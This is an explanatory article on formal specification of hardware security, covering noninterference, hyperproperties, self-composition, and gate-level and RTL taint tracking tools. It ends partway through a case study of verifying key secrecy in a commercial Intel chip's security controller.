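# Formally specifying hardware security properties, and what the difficulty predicts for specifying harmless AI output

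## What it means to say that a circuit does not leak a secret

A formal specification states, in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, what a system must do. A program can check a design against the specification and can sometimes prove that the design meets it in every possible situation. Chip designers rely on such checks because a flaw in finished silicon is hard, and often very expensive, to repair. Most of their specifications concern correct results. For example, an adder must return the sum of its inputs, and a memory must return the last value stored in it. For security, an encryption chip must not only produce the right ciphertext but also keep its key secret from anyone who watches its outputs. The secrecy requirement is harder to state, even before anyone tries to prove it.

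Anyone who wants to restrict an AI system to output that meets a formal specification will face the same difficulty. The output should leak no secret and should enable nothing harmful, but these are separate requirements, and only the first has an obvious counterpart in hardware. Computer scientists have had a definition of that counterpart since 1982, and chip designers have tried it on real products, so their experience offers some evidence about how much effort such a specification takes and where it fails. Readers need that definition to interpret the evidence, and they need to know a little about how circuits run to understand the definition.

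### Circuits, traces and ordinary assertions

A digital circuit consists of gates and registers. A gate computes a simple function of bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A circuit that contains only gates is combinational, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. A register takes the value at its input at each tick of a regular clock signal and holds it until the next tick. The time between two consecutive ticks is a clock cycle. A circuit with registers is sequential, and its outputs can depend on inputs from many cycles ago. Designers usually describe a chip at register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic between them, and software turns this description into gates.

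A trace records a system's inputs, states and outputs at every step of one run. In a circuit, each step is a clock cycle. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set of traces it can produce.

An ordinary assertion is a condition that each trace passes or fails by itself. For an adder with n-bit inputs a and b it reads:

`in every cycle: sum = (a + b) mod 2ⁿ`

One trace with a wrong sum in one cycle is enough to refute the assertion. Conditions that span several cycles are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "in every cycle from now on" and F means "in this cycle or some later one". For example, G(request → F grant) means that every request eventually receives a grant. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) uses this pattern as its standard example. Like the assertion about the sum, this formula is a condition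 on one trace at a time.

Several security rules have the same form. Clarkson and Schneider give two examples: a system may not write to the network after reading from a file, and nobody may perform an operation without the rights for it. In both cases, someone watching a single run could point to the moment of the violation. Such requirements are called trace properties. Formally, a trace property is a set P of permitted traces, and a system with trace set T satisfies it when T ⊆ P.

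"The key does not leak" cannot be checked from a single trace. Ryan Kastner's slides *Moving Hardware from "Security through Obscurity" to "Secure by Design"* use an encryption core as an example. The core takes a 128-bit message and a 128-bit key, and it has a data output and a one-bit control output named `ready_o`. Suppose a trace of this core shows an output word identical to the key. The core may have copied the key, or it may output the same fixed word on every run, and that word may happen to equal this run's key. The trace is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an engineer has to change the key, keep everything else the same, and run the core again.

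### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer turned this comparison into a definition for a computer shared by several groups of users. In the wording that Kastner quotes, one group is noninterfering with another if what it does with its commands "has no effect on what the second group of users can see". Formally, if every command from users with a high clearance is deleted from any history of commands, users with a low clearance must observe exactly what they observed before.

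A wire always carries some value, so deletion makes little sense for it, and the hardware version uses change instead. Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner (2021), in *Hardware Information Flow Tracking*, divide all inputs, outputs and state into high (here, secret) and low (public), and require that no change in the high inputs changes the low outputs. Most hardware work takes "does not leak" to mean noninterference in this sense, the requirement that changing the secret inputs never changes what a given observer sees.

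For a combinational circuit y = f(public, secret) the requirement fits on one line, which Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, write in essentially this form:

`∀ public, ∀ secret, ∀ secret′: f(public, secret) = f(public, secret′)`

This formula uses one value for the public input and two for the secret, and it compares two evaluations of the same circuit. An assertion about an adder involves only one set of inputs and one result.

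For a sequential circuit each evaluation becomes a whole run, and the notation has to speak of two runs at once. LTL has no means of doing so. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended it with quantifiers over traces and called the result HyperLTL. A formula begins with quantifiers such as ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("for some trace π"), and every signal name after that carries a label for the trace to which it belongs. Noninterference for a circuit then reads:

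`∀π. ∀π′. G(public_π = public_π′) → G(out_π = out_π′)`

The formula holds if any two runs of the circuit with the same public inputs in every cycle also have the same observable outputs in every cycle. The secret inputs may differ in any way. Clarkson and colleagues compare the public inputs only in the first state, which suits a program that reads its input once at the start. A circuit accepts new inputs in every cycle, so its public inputs must be compared in every cycle.

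Comparing whole runs matters because a secret can affect an output long after it enters the circuit. If a register stores a key bit in cycle 0 and drives an output pin from cycle 1, two runs with different key bits show the same value on the pin in cycle 0 and different values in cycle 1. In a large chip the delay can be thousands of cycles. A key can also be in a register before the run begins, and the engineer then has to treat the register's initial content as a secret input. The 1982 definition restricts only the effect of commands, so it does not cover a secret already in memory at the start.

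### Why no test of single traces can do the work

No assertion of the kind used for the adder, however long, accepts exactly the circuits that do not leak. An example with three circuits shows why. Each circuit receives a one-bit key and produces a one-bit output. Circuit A always outputs 0, circuit B outputs the key, and circuit C always outputs 1. None has a public input or memory, so a trace is a pair of a key and an output.

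| Circuit | Trace when the key is 0 | Trace when the key is 1 | Leaks the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0) | key 0, output 0 | key 1, output 0 | no |
| B (outputs the key) | key 0, output 0 | key 1, output 1 | yes |
| C (always 1) | key 0, output 1 | key 1, output 1 | no |

If some set P of permitted traces captured noninterference, it would have to contain both traces of circuit A and both traces of circuit C, because both circuits are secure. But B's trace for key 0 is also a trace of A, and its trace for key 1 is also a trace of C, so P would accept B, which reveals the whole key. Therefore no such P can exist. In fact, A and C together produce all four possible pairs of key and output, so any single-trace test that passes both of them passes every circuit.

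The proof rules out an exact test, but not stricter tests that also reject some harmless circuits. "The output is always 0" is an ordinary assertion, and any circuit that satisfies it is free of leaks, but the harmless circuit C fails it. A complete functional specification is more useful. If an assertion fixes every observable output as a function of public inputs alone, any circuit that satisfies it also satisfies noninterference. This doesn't work for an encryption core, because its data output must depend on the key. Functional specifications also don't usually fix every observable detail, such as the exact cycle in which `ready_o` changes. Engineers often settle for a test that errs on the strict side. The main example is taint tracking, which attaches an extra bit to each signal to mark a possible influence of the secret. It can produce false positives, which are reported flows that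 no pair of real runs exhibits.

Testing for leaks therefore requires pairs of runs that match in everything public and differ in the secret. A simulator that runs a chip a million times with random messages and keys, checking each run separately, will find wrong ciphertexts but can miss a leak entirely, because no two runs need have the same message. One pair that an observer can tell apart is enough to refute noninterference. A proof has to cover every pair, and with 2¹²⁸ possible keys for each message, nobody can do that by trying them all.

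### Hyperproperties, and why two runs are enough

Clarkson and Schneider named the wider class hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's traces, and in general it cannot be decided by inspecting traces one at a time. They define a trace property P as a set of traces, which a system with trace set T satisfies when T ⊆ P. They define a hyperproperty H as a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the acceptable systems, which the system satisfies when T ∈ H.

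Exactly four deterministic circuits map a one-bit key to a one-bit output: A, B, C and the inverter, which outputs the opposite of the key. As a hyperproperty, noninterference is the set {A, C}. Any trace property P also corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all systems whose traces all lie in P. But if that set contains A and C, it also contains every system whose traces all come from A or C, including B.

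Some hyperproperties have nothing to do with secrets. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service contract that requires the mean response time over all executions to stay below one second. Whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are, so the requirement can't be checked one execution at a time. It is also hard to verify because enough fast executions could always bring the mean down, so no finite set of slow ones refutes it.

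If a deterministic circuit violates noninterference, two finite runs are enough to show it, however large the chip. For ordinary assertions, computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if every violation contains a "bad thing" that an observer can detect after finitely many steps and that nothing later can undo, such as one wrong sum. Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea to sets of traces. They call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation contains a bad thing made of at most k finite traces. For noninterference, the bad thing is a pair of runs that have received the same public inputs up to some cycle and produce different outputs in that cycle. Neither later cycles nor extra runs can undo it, because the circuit accepts any input at any time and both runs can always continue with equal public inputs. Noninterference is therefore 2-safety.

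Other requirements need more runs. Suppose a system stores a secret as k shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all k shares across its executions. A violation can take k runs, one for each share, so the requirement is k-safety. Looser limits on leakage also raise the number. Clarkson and colleagues consider the requirement that a deterministic program with a uniformly distributed secret leaks at most n bits, as measured by how much an attacker's best single guess improves. It holds when no 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public input all look different to the observer. With n = 0 this is noninterference and involves two runs. Allowing one bit of leakage raises the number to three, and allowing eight bits raises it to 257. Strict secrecy is therefore the easiest of these requirements to check, which is one reason engineers begin with it even where they expect to relax it.

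The argument depends on determinism. Clarkson and Schneider found that Goguen and Meseguer's definition is a safety hyperproperty only for deterministic machines. Nondeterministic specifications, which permit several outputs for the same input, often need formulas that assert that another trace exists. According to Finkbeiner, checking a formula with only ∀ quantifiers takes memory logarithmic in the number of states, while a single switch from ∀ to ∃ makes it polynomial. Circuits at register-transfer level are deterministic once their inputs and initial contents are known, so hardware engineers can mostly use formulas with only ∀ quantifiers.

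### Self-composition

Self-composition, the standard method for checking noninterference exactly, treats two runs of a circuit as one run of two copies of it. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) developed the method for programs. In its simplest form, one runs a program P and then a copy P′ in which every variable has a new name, and asserts that public variables that start out equal also end up equal. Because hardware runs in parallel, the hardware version places the two copies side by side on the same clock. The engineer connects the public inputs of both copies to the same wires, leaves the secret inputs of each copy free, and asserts that the observable outputs of the two copies agree in every cycle.

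That last assertion is an ordinary one because each trace of the doubled design contains a pair of traces of the original, so the assertion can be checked on one trace at a time. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) notes that in temporal logic, plain LTL on single traces replaces the quantification over pairs after self-composition. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of it. The impossibility proof above still holds, since it concerns the traces of the original circuit and self-composition avoids it by building a different circuit.

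A two-input AND gate is small enough to show every step. Let y = a · b, where the dot stands for AND, with a secret and b public. The doubled design has one shared input b and two independent secrets a₁ and a₂:

`y₁ = a₁ · b`
`y₂ = a₂ · b`
`assert y₁ = y₂`

A solver now looks for values that break the assertion. This is a satisfiability (SAT) query, a check for whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a given formula true. The formula here is y₁ ≠ y₂, which is true exactly when b = 1 and a₁ ≠ a₂. Two of the eight possible assignments qualify. The solver returns one of them, say b = 1, a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1, for which the copies output 0 and 1. Noninterference therefore fails, and the assignment shows how to carry out the attack, since an observer who sets b to 1 can read the secret directly off the output.

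If we assume that b is 0, both copies output 0 for every choice of a₁ and a₂, so the query has no solution, which proves that nothing about a reaches y. Designers use an AND gate this way to block a secret, holding the other input at 0 while the secret is on the wire. The proof depends on the assumption, so someone has to show separately that the rest of the chip does hold b at 0 at those times. Self-composition also tests what a circuit computes, not how its wires run. If a secret bit a and its inverse feed the same AND gate, a path of wires connects a to the output, but the output is 0 for either value of a. The two copies always agree, so self-composition correctly finds no leak.

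When a design contains registers, one SAT query for one cycle is no longer enough. For example, if a register is placed after the AND gate, the output in each cycle is a · b from the cycle before. If the register starts at 0 in both copies, they agree in cycle 0 but can disagree from cycle 1. A model checker, a tool that examines every state a design can reach, finds this two-cycle counterexample. Fan and colleagues also describe using a SAT query for combinational logic and a model-checked safety property for sequential logic.

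A design with n bits of register storage has up to 2ⁿ states, and two copies together have up to 2²ⁿ. Finkbeiner's bound for ∀-only formulas is modest only relative to the number of states, which doubles with each additional register bit, so it offers little reassurance for a processor with many thousands of register bits. Clarkson and colleagues called their 2014 prototype impractical for real-world programs. Engineers have since found many ways to reduce the work, including single-copy taint methods, but checking noninterference exactly on a whole chip remains computationally demanding.

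### Sources, sinks and security classes

Hardware engineers describe a leak as a flow from a source to a sink. The source is the signal whose influence they want to restrict, and the sink is the signal it must not influence. Kastner writes the requirement for his encryption core as `key_i =/=> data_o`, which means that nothing may flow from the key input to the data output. Noninterference defines the crossed-out arrow.

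When a chip holds many kinds of information, someone has to decide which flows to allow. The framework for this is older than noninterference. In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigned a security class to every object that can hold information, and defined a relation A → B, which holds when information of class A may flow into class B. She argued from simple programs that this relation must be transitive. If a program may copy a into b and then b into c, a can in effect reach c, so a policy that permits both copies but forbids the direct one is inconsistent. A value computed from two others also needs a class, and Denning gives it the lowest class into which both may flow, called the join of their classes. With a finite number of classes and a lowest class for public constants, the result is a lattice, which is a partial order in which any two elements have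 a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

The smallest useful lattice has two classes, L (public) and H (secret), and permits flow from L to H but not from H to L. Military levels, from unclassified to top secret, form a longer chain. Denning's example of a lattice that is not a chain classifies records about individuals, which may contain medical, financial and criminal information. Each class is a subset of these three properties, and information may flow only into a class that includes all the properties of its current class. For example, medical information may flow into a combined medical and financial file but not into a purely financial one.

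Denning also noticed that information can flow through an instruction that never runs. Her example is `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts with a value other than 0. If a is not 0, the program leaves b unchanged, and an observer who sees this learns that a is not 0. Denning calls this an implicit flow. A rule that followed only executed assignments would miss it. Noninterference catches it without special treatment, because a run where a is 0 and a run where it is not end with different values of b.

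Hu and colleagues apply the framework to chips. The objects that hold information are ports, wires, registers and memory blocks, and the operations between them are gates and arithmetic units. They note that a chip usually has far more such objects than a software system has files and users, and that most hardware policies use only two classes. The lattice lists the flows that the designer permits, and noninterference defines when a flow exists. For a lattice with more than two classes, Clarkson and colleagues write one noninterference condition for each forbidden direction and require all of them to hold.

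The same formula covers integrity, the requirement that untrusted parties cannot tamper with something important. An example in the survey by Hu and colleagues is that a user-level program can never modify the system configuration. The program is the source and the configuration register is the sink, so two runs with the same trusted inputs must leave the same value in the register even if the program acts differently. This reverses the positions used for confidentiality, where the sensitive item is at the source and outsiders watch the sink. Because the formula is the same, a tool that checks one property can check the other.

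### What the writer of the property must choose

Noninterference has an exact definition, but applying it requires choices that the circuit does not determine. Before any tool can run, a person has to specify a source, a sink, an observer model and a list of permitted exceptions.

In the encryption core, the key arrives at the input `key_i`, so that input is a source. Real chips also keep copies of keys in memory and compute further keys from them, and a property that names only the input port does not cover a key that was in a register before the run began. The engineer has to list the sinks as well. Kastner writes two assertions for the same core, one for `data_o` and one for `ready_o`, because a secret can leak through a status signal as well as through a data bus. The proof does not cover any output that the engineer forgets to list.

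The observer model lists what an attacker is assumed to see, such as output values, timing or memory addresses. Clarkson and colleagues show why it matters with a program that holds a secret number h and subtracts 1 from it until it reaches 0. None of the program's output depends on h, and the program satisfies their two-run formula. But it takes longer for a larger h, so an attacker who can time it can estimate the secret. In hardware, a property that compares `ready_o` between two runs in every cycle would expose the corresponding leak, because it fails if the signal rises in cycle 40 of one run and cycle 55 of the other. Some published definitions deliberately count two runs as equal if they show the same values in the same order, however long each value lasts, and the circuit would pass under such a definition. Attackers can also measure power consumption and electromagnetic radiation,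 which a trace that records only bits does not include.

Any chip that uses its secret needs exceptions. A correct encryption core violates `key_i =/=> data_o`, because a different key gives a different ciphertext. Deliberately stating that such a flow is permitted is called declassification. For a larger design, in which a key memory feeds a block for the standard cipher AES, Kastner writes an assertion that the key reaches no output except through that block. The assertion catches a stray connection from the key memory to the rest of the chip, but it would accept a faulty AES block that placed the raw key on its own output.

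## Tracking information through every gate of a circuit

Taint tracking works on a single copy of the design, instead of the two that self-composition uses. It sets the taint bit to 1 at the source and 0 at every other input, then computes which signals the source may have influenced. If the taint bit at the sink becomes 1, the tool reports a flow.

Older forms of taint tracking follow a program's instructions and mark a result as tainted whenever one of its operands is, but they can miss implicit flows and timing leaks. *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* (Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues, 2009) introduced gate-level information flow tracking (GLIFT), which tracks taint through individual logic gates instead. The paper used the taint bit to mark untrusted data, but the same logic can track a secret.

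### The rule for one gate

An AND gate with output y = a · b has three taint bits, aᵗ, bᵗ and yᵗ, one for each signal. The output should be tainted if changing the tainted inputs, with the untainted inputs held fixed, could change y. There are four cases. The crude rule in the last column taints the output whenever any input is tainted.

| Tainted inputs | Can a change to them alter y? | Precise yᵗ | Crude yᵗ |
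|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | 0 | 0 |
| only a | only when b = 1 | b | 1 |
| only b | only when a = 1 | a | 1 |
| both | always | 1 | 1 |

The last row needs a moment's thought. If both inputs are 0, changing either one alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both turns it into 1, so the output does depend on the tainted inputs. With + for OR, the four cases combine into one formula, shown here above the crude rule:

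`precise: yᵗ = aᵗ·bᵗ + aᵗ·b + a·bᵗ`
`crude:   yᵗ = aᵗ + bᵗ`

An AND gate's two input values and two taint bits have 16 combinations. The crude rule taints the output in 12 of them and the precise rule in 8. The rules differ in the four combinations where one input is tainted and the other is an untainted 0, which forces the output to 0 whatever the tainted input is. *Imprecise Security* (Hu, Becker and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a circuit that ANDs a 32-bit secret with the constant 3, which preserves only the lowest two bits. The crude rule marks all 32 bits of the result as secret, while the precise rule marks two.

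Hu, Oberg and colleagues work out the rules for the other basic gates in *Theoretical Fundamentals of Gate Level Information Flow Tracking* (2011). An inverter passes taint on unchanged. An untainted 1 blocks taint in an OR gate, just as an untainted 0 does in an AND gate. The output of an exclusive-or (XOR) gate flips whenever one of its inputs flips, so no input value can block taint and the crude rule is already exact.

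### From one gate to a whole chip

To cover a chip, a tool goes through its netlist, the list of gates and the wires between them. It adds the matching taint logic beside each gate and connects this logic the same way the gates are connected. Each register gets a companion that stores a taint bit, so taint at the register's input in one cycle appears at its output in the next. A key bit that stays in a register for a thousand cycles before reaching a pin is therefore still tainted when it gets there.

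Tiwari and colleagues use a one-bit counter to show how much the choice of rule matters in a circuit with registers. The counter flips its value every cycle unless a reset signal clears it to 0. Its next value depends on its current one, so under the crude rule, once the counter is tainted, it stays tainted forever. Under the precise rule, an untainted reset removes the taint because it acts as an untainted 0 at an AND gate, which forces the counter to 0.

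In principle, an engineer could derive one exact rule for a whole processor from its truth table, as for the AND gate. But the small prototype processor that Tiwari and colleagues built has 769 bits of state, so its table would have about 2⁷⁶⁹ rows. Working gate by gate instead takes effort proportional to the number of gates.

### Why implicit flows and timing show up

A program can leak information through an assignment that it skips, as in Denning's `if a = 0 then b := 0`. In hardware, this statement becomes a multiplexer, a small circuit that uses a select signal to choose which of two data inputs to pass on. The inputs here are 0 and the old value of b, and the comparison of a with 0 drives the select signal. The circuit never skips the assignment, because the multiplexer's gates output a value for b in every cycle. If a is secret, the select signal is tainted, and the taint can reach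 b whether or not b changes.

Timing leaks become visible for a similar reason. A difference in timing is a difference in the value of some wire in some cycle, so the tracking logic needs no separate theory of time. If an encryption core finishes earlier for some keys than for others, some register that controls `ready_o` must hold different values in the same cycle for different keys. The tracking logic treats that register like any other, and taint from the key reaches `ready_o` along the wires that cause the delay.

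Power consumption and radio emissions remain invisible, as in any trace of bits, and Tiwari and colleagues exclude physical tampering too.

This thoroughness causes a practical problem for a processor that tracks taint while it runs. If a program branches on a tainted value, the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, becomes tainted, and the taint soon spreads to almost everything else in the processor. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this by removing ordinary conditional branches and allowing only loops with a fixed bound. UC Santa Barbara's *GLIFT at a High Level*, a later work from the same group, described the result as a "very restricted and generally horrible little processor". With the tracking logic built in, the overhead was around 1.7 times, though the group says that later designs reduced it to 2%. Most hardware teams would use the logic only during design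 and leave it out of the finished chip, which then has no overhead.

### Why no flow escapes

The tracking logic never misses a flow in the circuit it models. Suppose two runs have the same public inputs but different secrets, and the sink differs between them in some cycle. In either run, the only circuit input that differs from the other run is the source, which is tainted. If a gate's output differs between the runs, at least one of its inputs must differ, and every input that differs is already tainted. Changing only tainted inputs was therefore enough to change the output, and the precise rule sets the output's taint to 1 exactly when this is possible. Registers copy both values and taint, so repeating this step along the wires and through the cycles shows that the sink is tainted too. Cruder rules only add taint, so the argument also holds for them.

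If the sink stays free of taint throughout a run, changing the secret could not have changed the output for those public inputs. One simulation with taint tracking therefore tests all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit key, whereas an ordinary simulation tests only one.

The argument also relies on a complete description of every component. A gate's truth table is such a description, so someone can check the gate's taint rule once and reuse it in millions of places. Without a complete description, nobody could show that a component's rule catches every influence.

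### Where precise gates still mislead

The argument works in one direction only. A tainted sink does not prove a leak, even if every gate has its precise rule. Fan and colleagues give a three-gate example:

`a = c · d`
`b = (not c) · d`
`y = a · b`

Only c is secret. Because c and its inverse are never both 1, a and b are never both 1, so y is always 0 and reveals nothing about c. Now suppose that c = 0 and d = 1. Since d is an untainted 1, it doesn't block c, so a and b both depend on c and the precise rule correctly taints them. Both inputs to the last gate are then tainted, and the rule taints y because it treats them as if they could both become 1. The taint on y is a false positive, even though each rule is correct for its own gate.

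The signal c drives both inputs of the last gate, and the only possible change swaps their values. The gate's rule, however, treats the inputs as if they could change independently. Engineers use the term reconvergent fanout when a signal splits into several paths that later meet, as c does here.

Fan and colleagues distinguish two causes of false positives. Local imprecision comes from a crude rule for a single component, and a better rule removes it. Correlation-based imprecision comes from treating related signals as independent, so it remains however precise the rule for each gate is. In their experience, most false positives come from local imprecision.

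Reconvergence also occurs in the multiplexer, one of the most common parts of any chip. A multiplexer built from gates sends its select signal along two paths that meet at a final OR gate. If both data inputs are an untainted 1, the output is 1 whatever the select signal is, but a tainted select signal still taints the output. In a 2011 paper, Hu and colleagues fix this by adding a redundant gate that computes the AND of the two data inputs and feeds the final OR gate. The multiplexer's output stays the same, but the new gate supplies an untainted 1 that blocks the taint. They also prove that a similar fix works for any combinational function if the circuit includes every such redundant term, but the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

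### What exact tracking costs

Hu and colleagues also measured how much gate-by-gate tracking differs from exact tracking on small circuits. For the carry output of a 4-bit adder, exact logic reports taint for 79.4% of all combinations of input values and taint bits, and gate-by-gate logic for 86.9%. For several other outputs, the two methods agree completely. In a large design, a single false positive can spread, and Hu and colleagues warn that a tainted state machine can taint the whole design within a few cycles.

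For a 4-bit arithmetic unit with ten inputs, deriving exact taint logic from the truth table took almost two hours, while the gate-by-gate method took 0.23 seconds. Beyond about 12 input bits, the truth-table method was too slow to use.

No algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty in general, although published descriptions of it differ. Hu, Becker and colleagues call constructing an exact model NP-complete, a class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. UC Santa Barbara places it in co-NP. The two labels suit opposite forms of one question. Showing that an input can affect an output takes only one assignment of values for which it does, and finding that assignment is a satisfiability problem, whereas showing that the input can never affect the output requires ruling out every assignment.

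Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues go further in *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design* (2017) and call precise tracking undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. They cite a 1977 result by Denning and Denning about programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A chip has a fixed number of registers, so a computer could in principle find the answer for any particular chip, though the search may take too long to be practical.

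### Larger building blocks

If exact tracking is out of reach and crude tracking produces too many false positives, tool builders have to decide where to spend their effort. Ardeshiricham and colleagues attach taint rules to the operations in the designer's own register-transfer-level code, before software breaks them into gates. Their tool, RTLIFT, reads a design in the hardware language Verilog and produces a new Verilog design that includes the taint logic. For a multiplexer that outputs b when s is 1 and a otherwise, it can use this rule:

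`yᵗ = (s ? bᵗ : aᵗ) + sᵗ · (aᵗ + bᵗ + (a ⊕ b))`

The first part is the taint of the input that the multiplexer currently selects. The second part adds the taint of the select signal, but only if a data input is tainted or the two data inputs differ (⊕ stands for XOR). The rule avoids the false positive with two untainted 1s because it covers the whole multiplexer.

In a test with 2²⁰ random inputs per circuit, gate-level rules produced more taint than RTLIFT in every circuit. For a 16-bit multiplier, they marked about 37 more output bits as tainted per hundred inputs. RTLIFT was also faster. It took 2 minutes and 14 seconds to find that the key of a 32-bit RSA cipher core influences the core's ready signal, while the gate-level version took more than 10 minutes. For the 128-bit core, the gate-level version did not finish within an hour.

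*CellIFT* (Solt, Gras and Razavi, 2022) tracks information at a level in between. Its building blocks are cells such as adders and multiplexers, which design software already uses internally, and each cell has a precise taint rule with one taint bit for every data bit. Fan and colleagues treat CellIFT as the state of the art, but they measured large overheads on modern processors. Mega-BOOM, the largest version of the open-source BOOM processor core, has 136,000 cells. CellIFT increased the design to 5.81 times its original size and made simulation 143.72 times slower, so a set of tests that takes one day without tracking would take more than twenty weeks.

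### Adding precision only where it matters

All of these tools fix their precision for the entire design. But most of a processor has little effect on any particular sink, and a false taint does no harm if it never reaches the sink. *Compass* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts with crude rules everywhere and refines them in response to false positives. This approach comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a general technique in which a tool analyses a simplified model and adds detail only when the simplification has caused a false alarm. According to Fan and colleagues, Compass still needs an engineer who knows the design to decide how to change the rules.

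Fan and colleagues automated that decision in a tool called CEGAR-T, which they presented in September 2026. It runs random tests on a processor with crude taint logic until taint reaches the sink, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It repeats the same run with precise rules for every cell. If the sink is now free of taint, the alarm was false.
2. If taint remains, a solver looks for a second run with the same public inputs and a different value at the sink. This is self-composition with one copy fixed to the run in question, and it settles whether the leak is real.
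3. If the precise rules removed the taint, another solver looks for the smallest set of cells whose rules must change to stop this alarm.
4. The tool makes each of those rules more precise, but only for the pattern of tainted inputs that caused the trouble.

For an AND gate where a is tainted and b is an untainted 0, the last step replaces `aᵗ + bᵗ` with `bᵗ + aᵗ·b`. The new rule removes every false positive of this kind and is still simpler than the fully precise rule. Once enough tests have made alarms rare, the tool freezes the taint logic and uses it for a much larger set of tests, checking any remaining alarms individually.

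Fan and colleagues evaluated the logic on six open-source processor cores: Ibex, Rocket and four sizes of BOOM. The task was the safe instruction set problem, which is to determine whether a given set of instructions takes the same time whatever data it processes. The source was the contents of the data registers, and the sink was the signal that marks an instruction's completion. They refined the logic with 60,000 random tests of 20 instructions each, then measured its speed on 200,000 tests of 50 instructions each. The table shows geometric means over the six cores, relative to the same core without tracking.

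| Taint logic | Number of cells | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| CellIFT, one taint bit per data bit | 5.64 times | 34.65 times |
| CellIFT rules, one taint bit per word | 4.99 times | 6.16 times |
| Crude rules everywhere | no figure | 67.17 times |
| CEGAR-T | 1.42 times | 1.79 times |

Much of CEGAR-T's gain in speed comes from keeping a single taint bit for each word, such as a 64-bit number, which alone reduces the slowdown from 34.65 to 6.16. Refinement, a more complex change, accounts for the rest. On Mega-BOOM, the tool had to refine only 751 cells. A word-level bit can cause false positives when a secret occupies only part of a word, although none appeared in these tests. The crude rules had the simplest logic but were the slowest option, because checking false alarms took more than 70% of the running time.

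The refined logic raised at most two false alarms per core in the 200,000 tests. CEGAR-T does not refine its rules to handle correlated signals, which Fan and colleagues leave to future work. *Advancing Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, addresses this problem by making refinement account for reconvergence. Memory is another open problem. The evaluation left it out of the processor models, and according to *HybriDIFT*, a project on tracking in memories, instrumenting large memories with existing methods adds a lot of overhead.

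### Testing and proof

Fan and colleagues found no real leak in any of the six cores, but they limit this claim to the tests they ran. Each test covers every possible value in the data registers, but for only one sequence of instructions, and 200,000 random sequences are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A leak that requires a rare combination of instructions could easily go undetected.

A proof has to cover every input sequence, so an engineer uses a model checker on the design and its taint logic to determine whether the sink's taint bit can ever become 1. If it can't, the design satisfies noninterference for that source and sink, however crude the taint rules are. If it can, the engineer still has to find out whether information actually flows from the source to the sink.

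Crude rules are therefore worth trying first in a proof. Ardeshiricham and colleagues did this when trying to prove that one device's requests on a shared bus cannot delay another device. The crude rules were enough when each device had fixed time slots. When the devices were instead split into two groups, with fixed slots for each group and turn-taking within it, the crude rules showed a flow between the groups, and only the precise rules could prove that there was none. Hu, Becker and colleagues, however, describe a property that the solver could prove with crude rules but could not prove in reasonable time with precise ones.

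Researchers also continue to improve exact proofs that use two copies of a design, a method called self-composition. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) adapts IC3, a standard model-checking algorithm, to these doubled designs.

### Labels in the design language

A designer can write the security policy into the source code instead of adding taint logic to a finished design. Danfeng Zhang and colleagues did this in 2015 with SecVerilog, which extends Verilog with security labels. The designer gives each variable a label, in effect one of Denning's security classes, and a type checker examines the code before simulation. If a secret value could flow into a public variable, the checker rejects the design. A design that passes obeys the policy in every run, and the finished chip needs no extra tracking logic.

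The checker has no access to actual signal values, so it must infer from the code which values are possible at each point. Ardeshiricham and colleagues argue that this is less precise than tracking during simulation. They also object to the work of labeling, although they had a competing tool to promote. A chip may need hundreds or thousands of flow properties, and different properties can require different labels on the same code. In a cryptographic core, for example, a designer who has shown that the key does not affect the timing of the outputs would have to relabel the design to show that only the key and the plaintext affect the ciphertext. With taint logic, the designer generates the instrumented design once and changes only which inputs start tainted and which outputs to watch.

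## Proving that a key cannot leave a commercial chip's security controller

A manufacturer that wants to prove that a real product has no leaks soon reaches the limits of its tools. In *Formal Verification of Taint-propagation Security Properties in a Commercial SoC Design* (2014), Subramanyan and Arora described how they checked part of an Intel chip intended for tablets in 2015. They withheld many design details and did not name the tool, but for each requirement they explained what they had to simplify or assume before the tool could finish.

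### The security controller

The chip has several processor cores for the operating system and apps, and an on-chip network connects them to memory and to blocks such as the display and camera. One of these blocks is a security controller, which handles secure boot and digital rights management (DRM), which protects films and other media against copying. The controller has its own small processor, its own memory and several encryption engines. Its processor runs authenticated firmware, which is software supplied as part of the device. For DRM keys, the most likely attacker is the tablet's owner.

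Subramanyan and Arora gave every property the same three parts:

- the source, a set of signals at register-transfer level where taint starts;
- the destination, a set of signals that taint must not reach (the sink);
- conditions, written in temporal logic, that must hold at particular points, such as when the taint starts or ends.

The tool either proves the property or returns a trace in which taint travels from source to destination.

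### Secrecy of the chip key

DRM applications use a hardware key called the CKey. The firmware can make an encryption engine take this key directly from the hardware and encrypt or decrypt data with it, but must never read the key itself. This restriction limits the damage that a firmware error can do.

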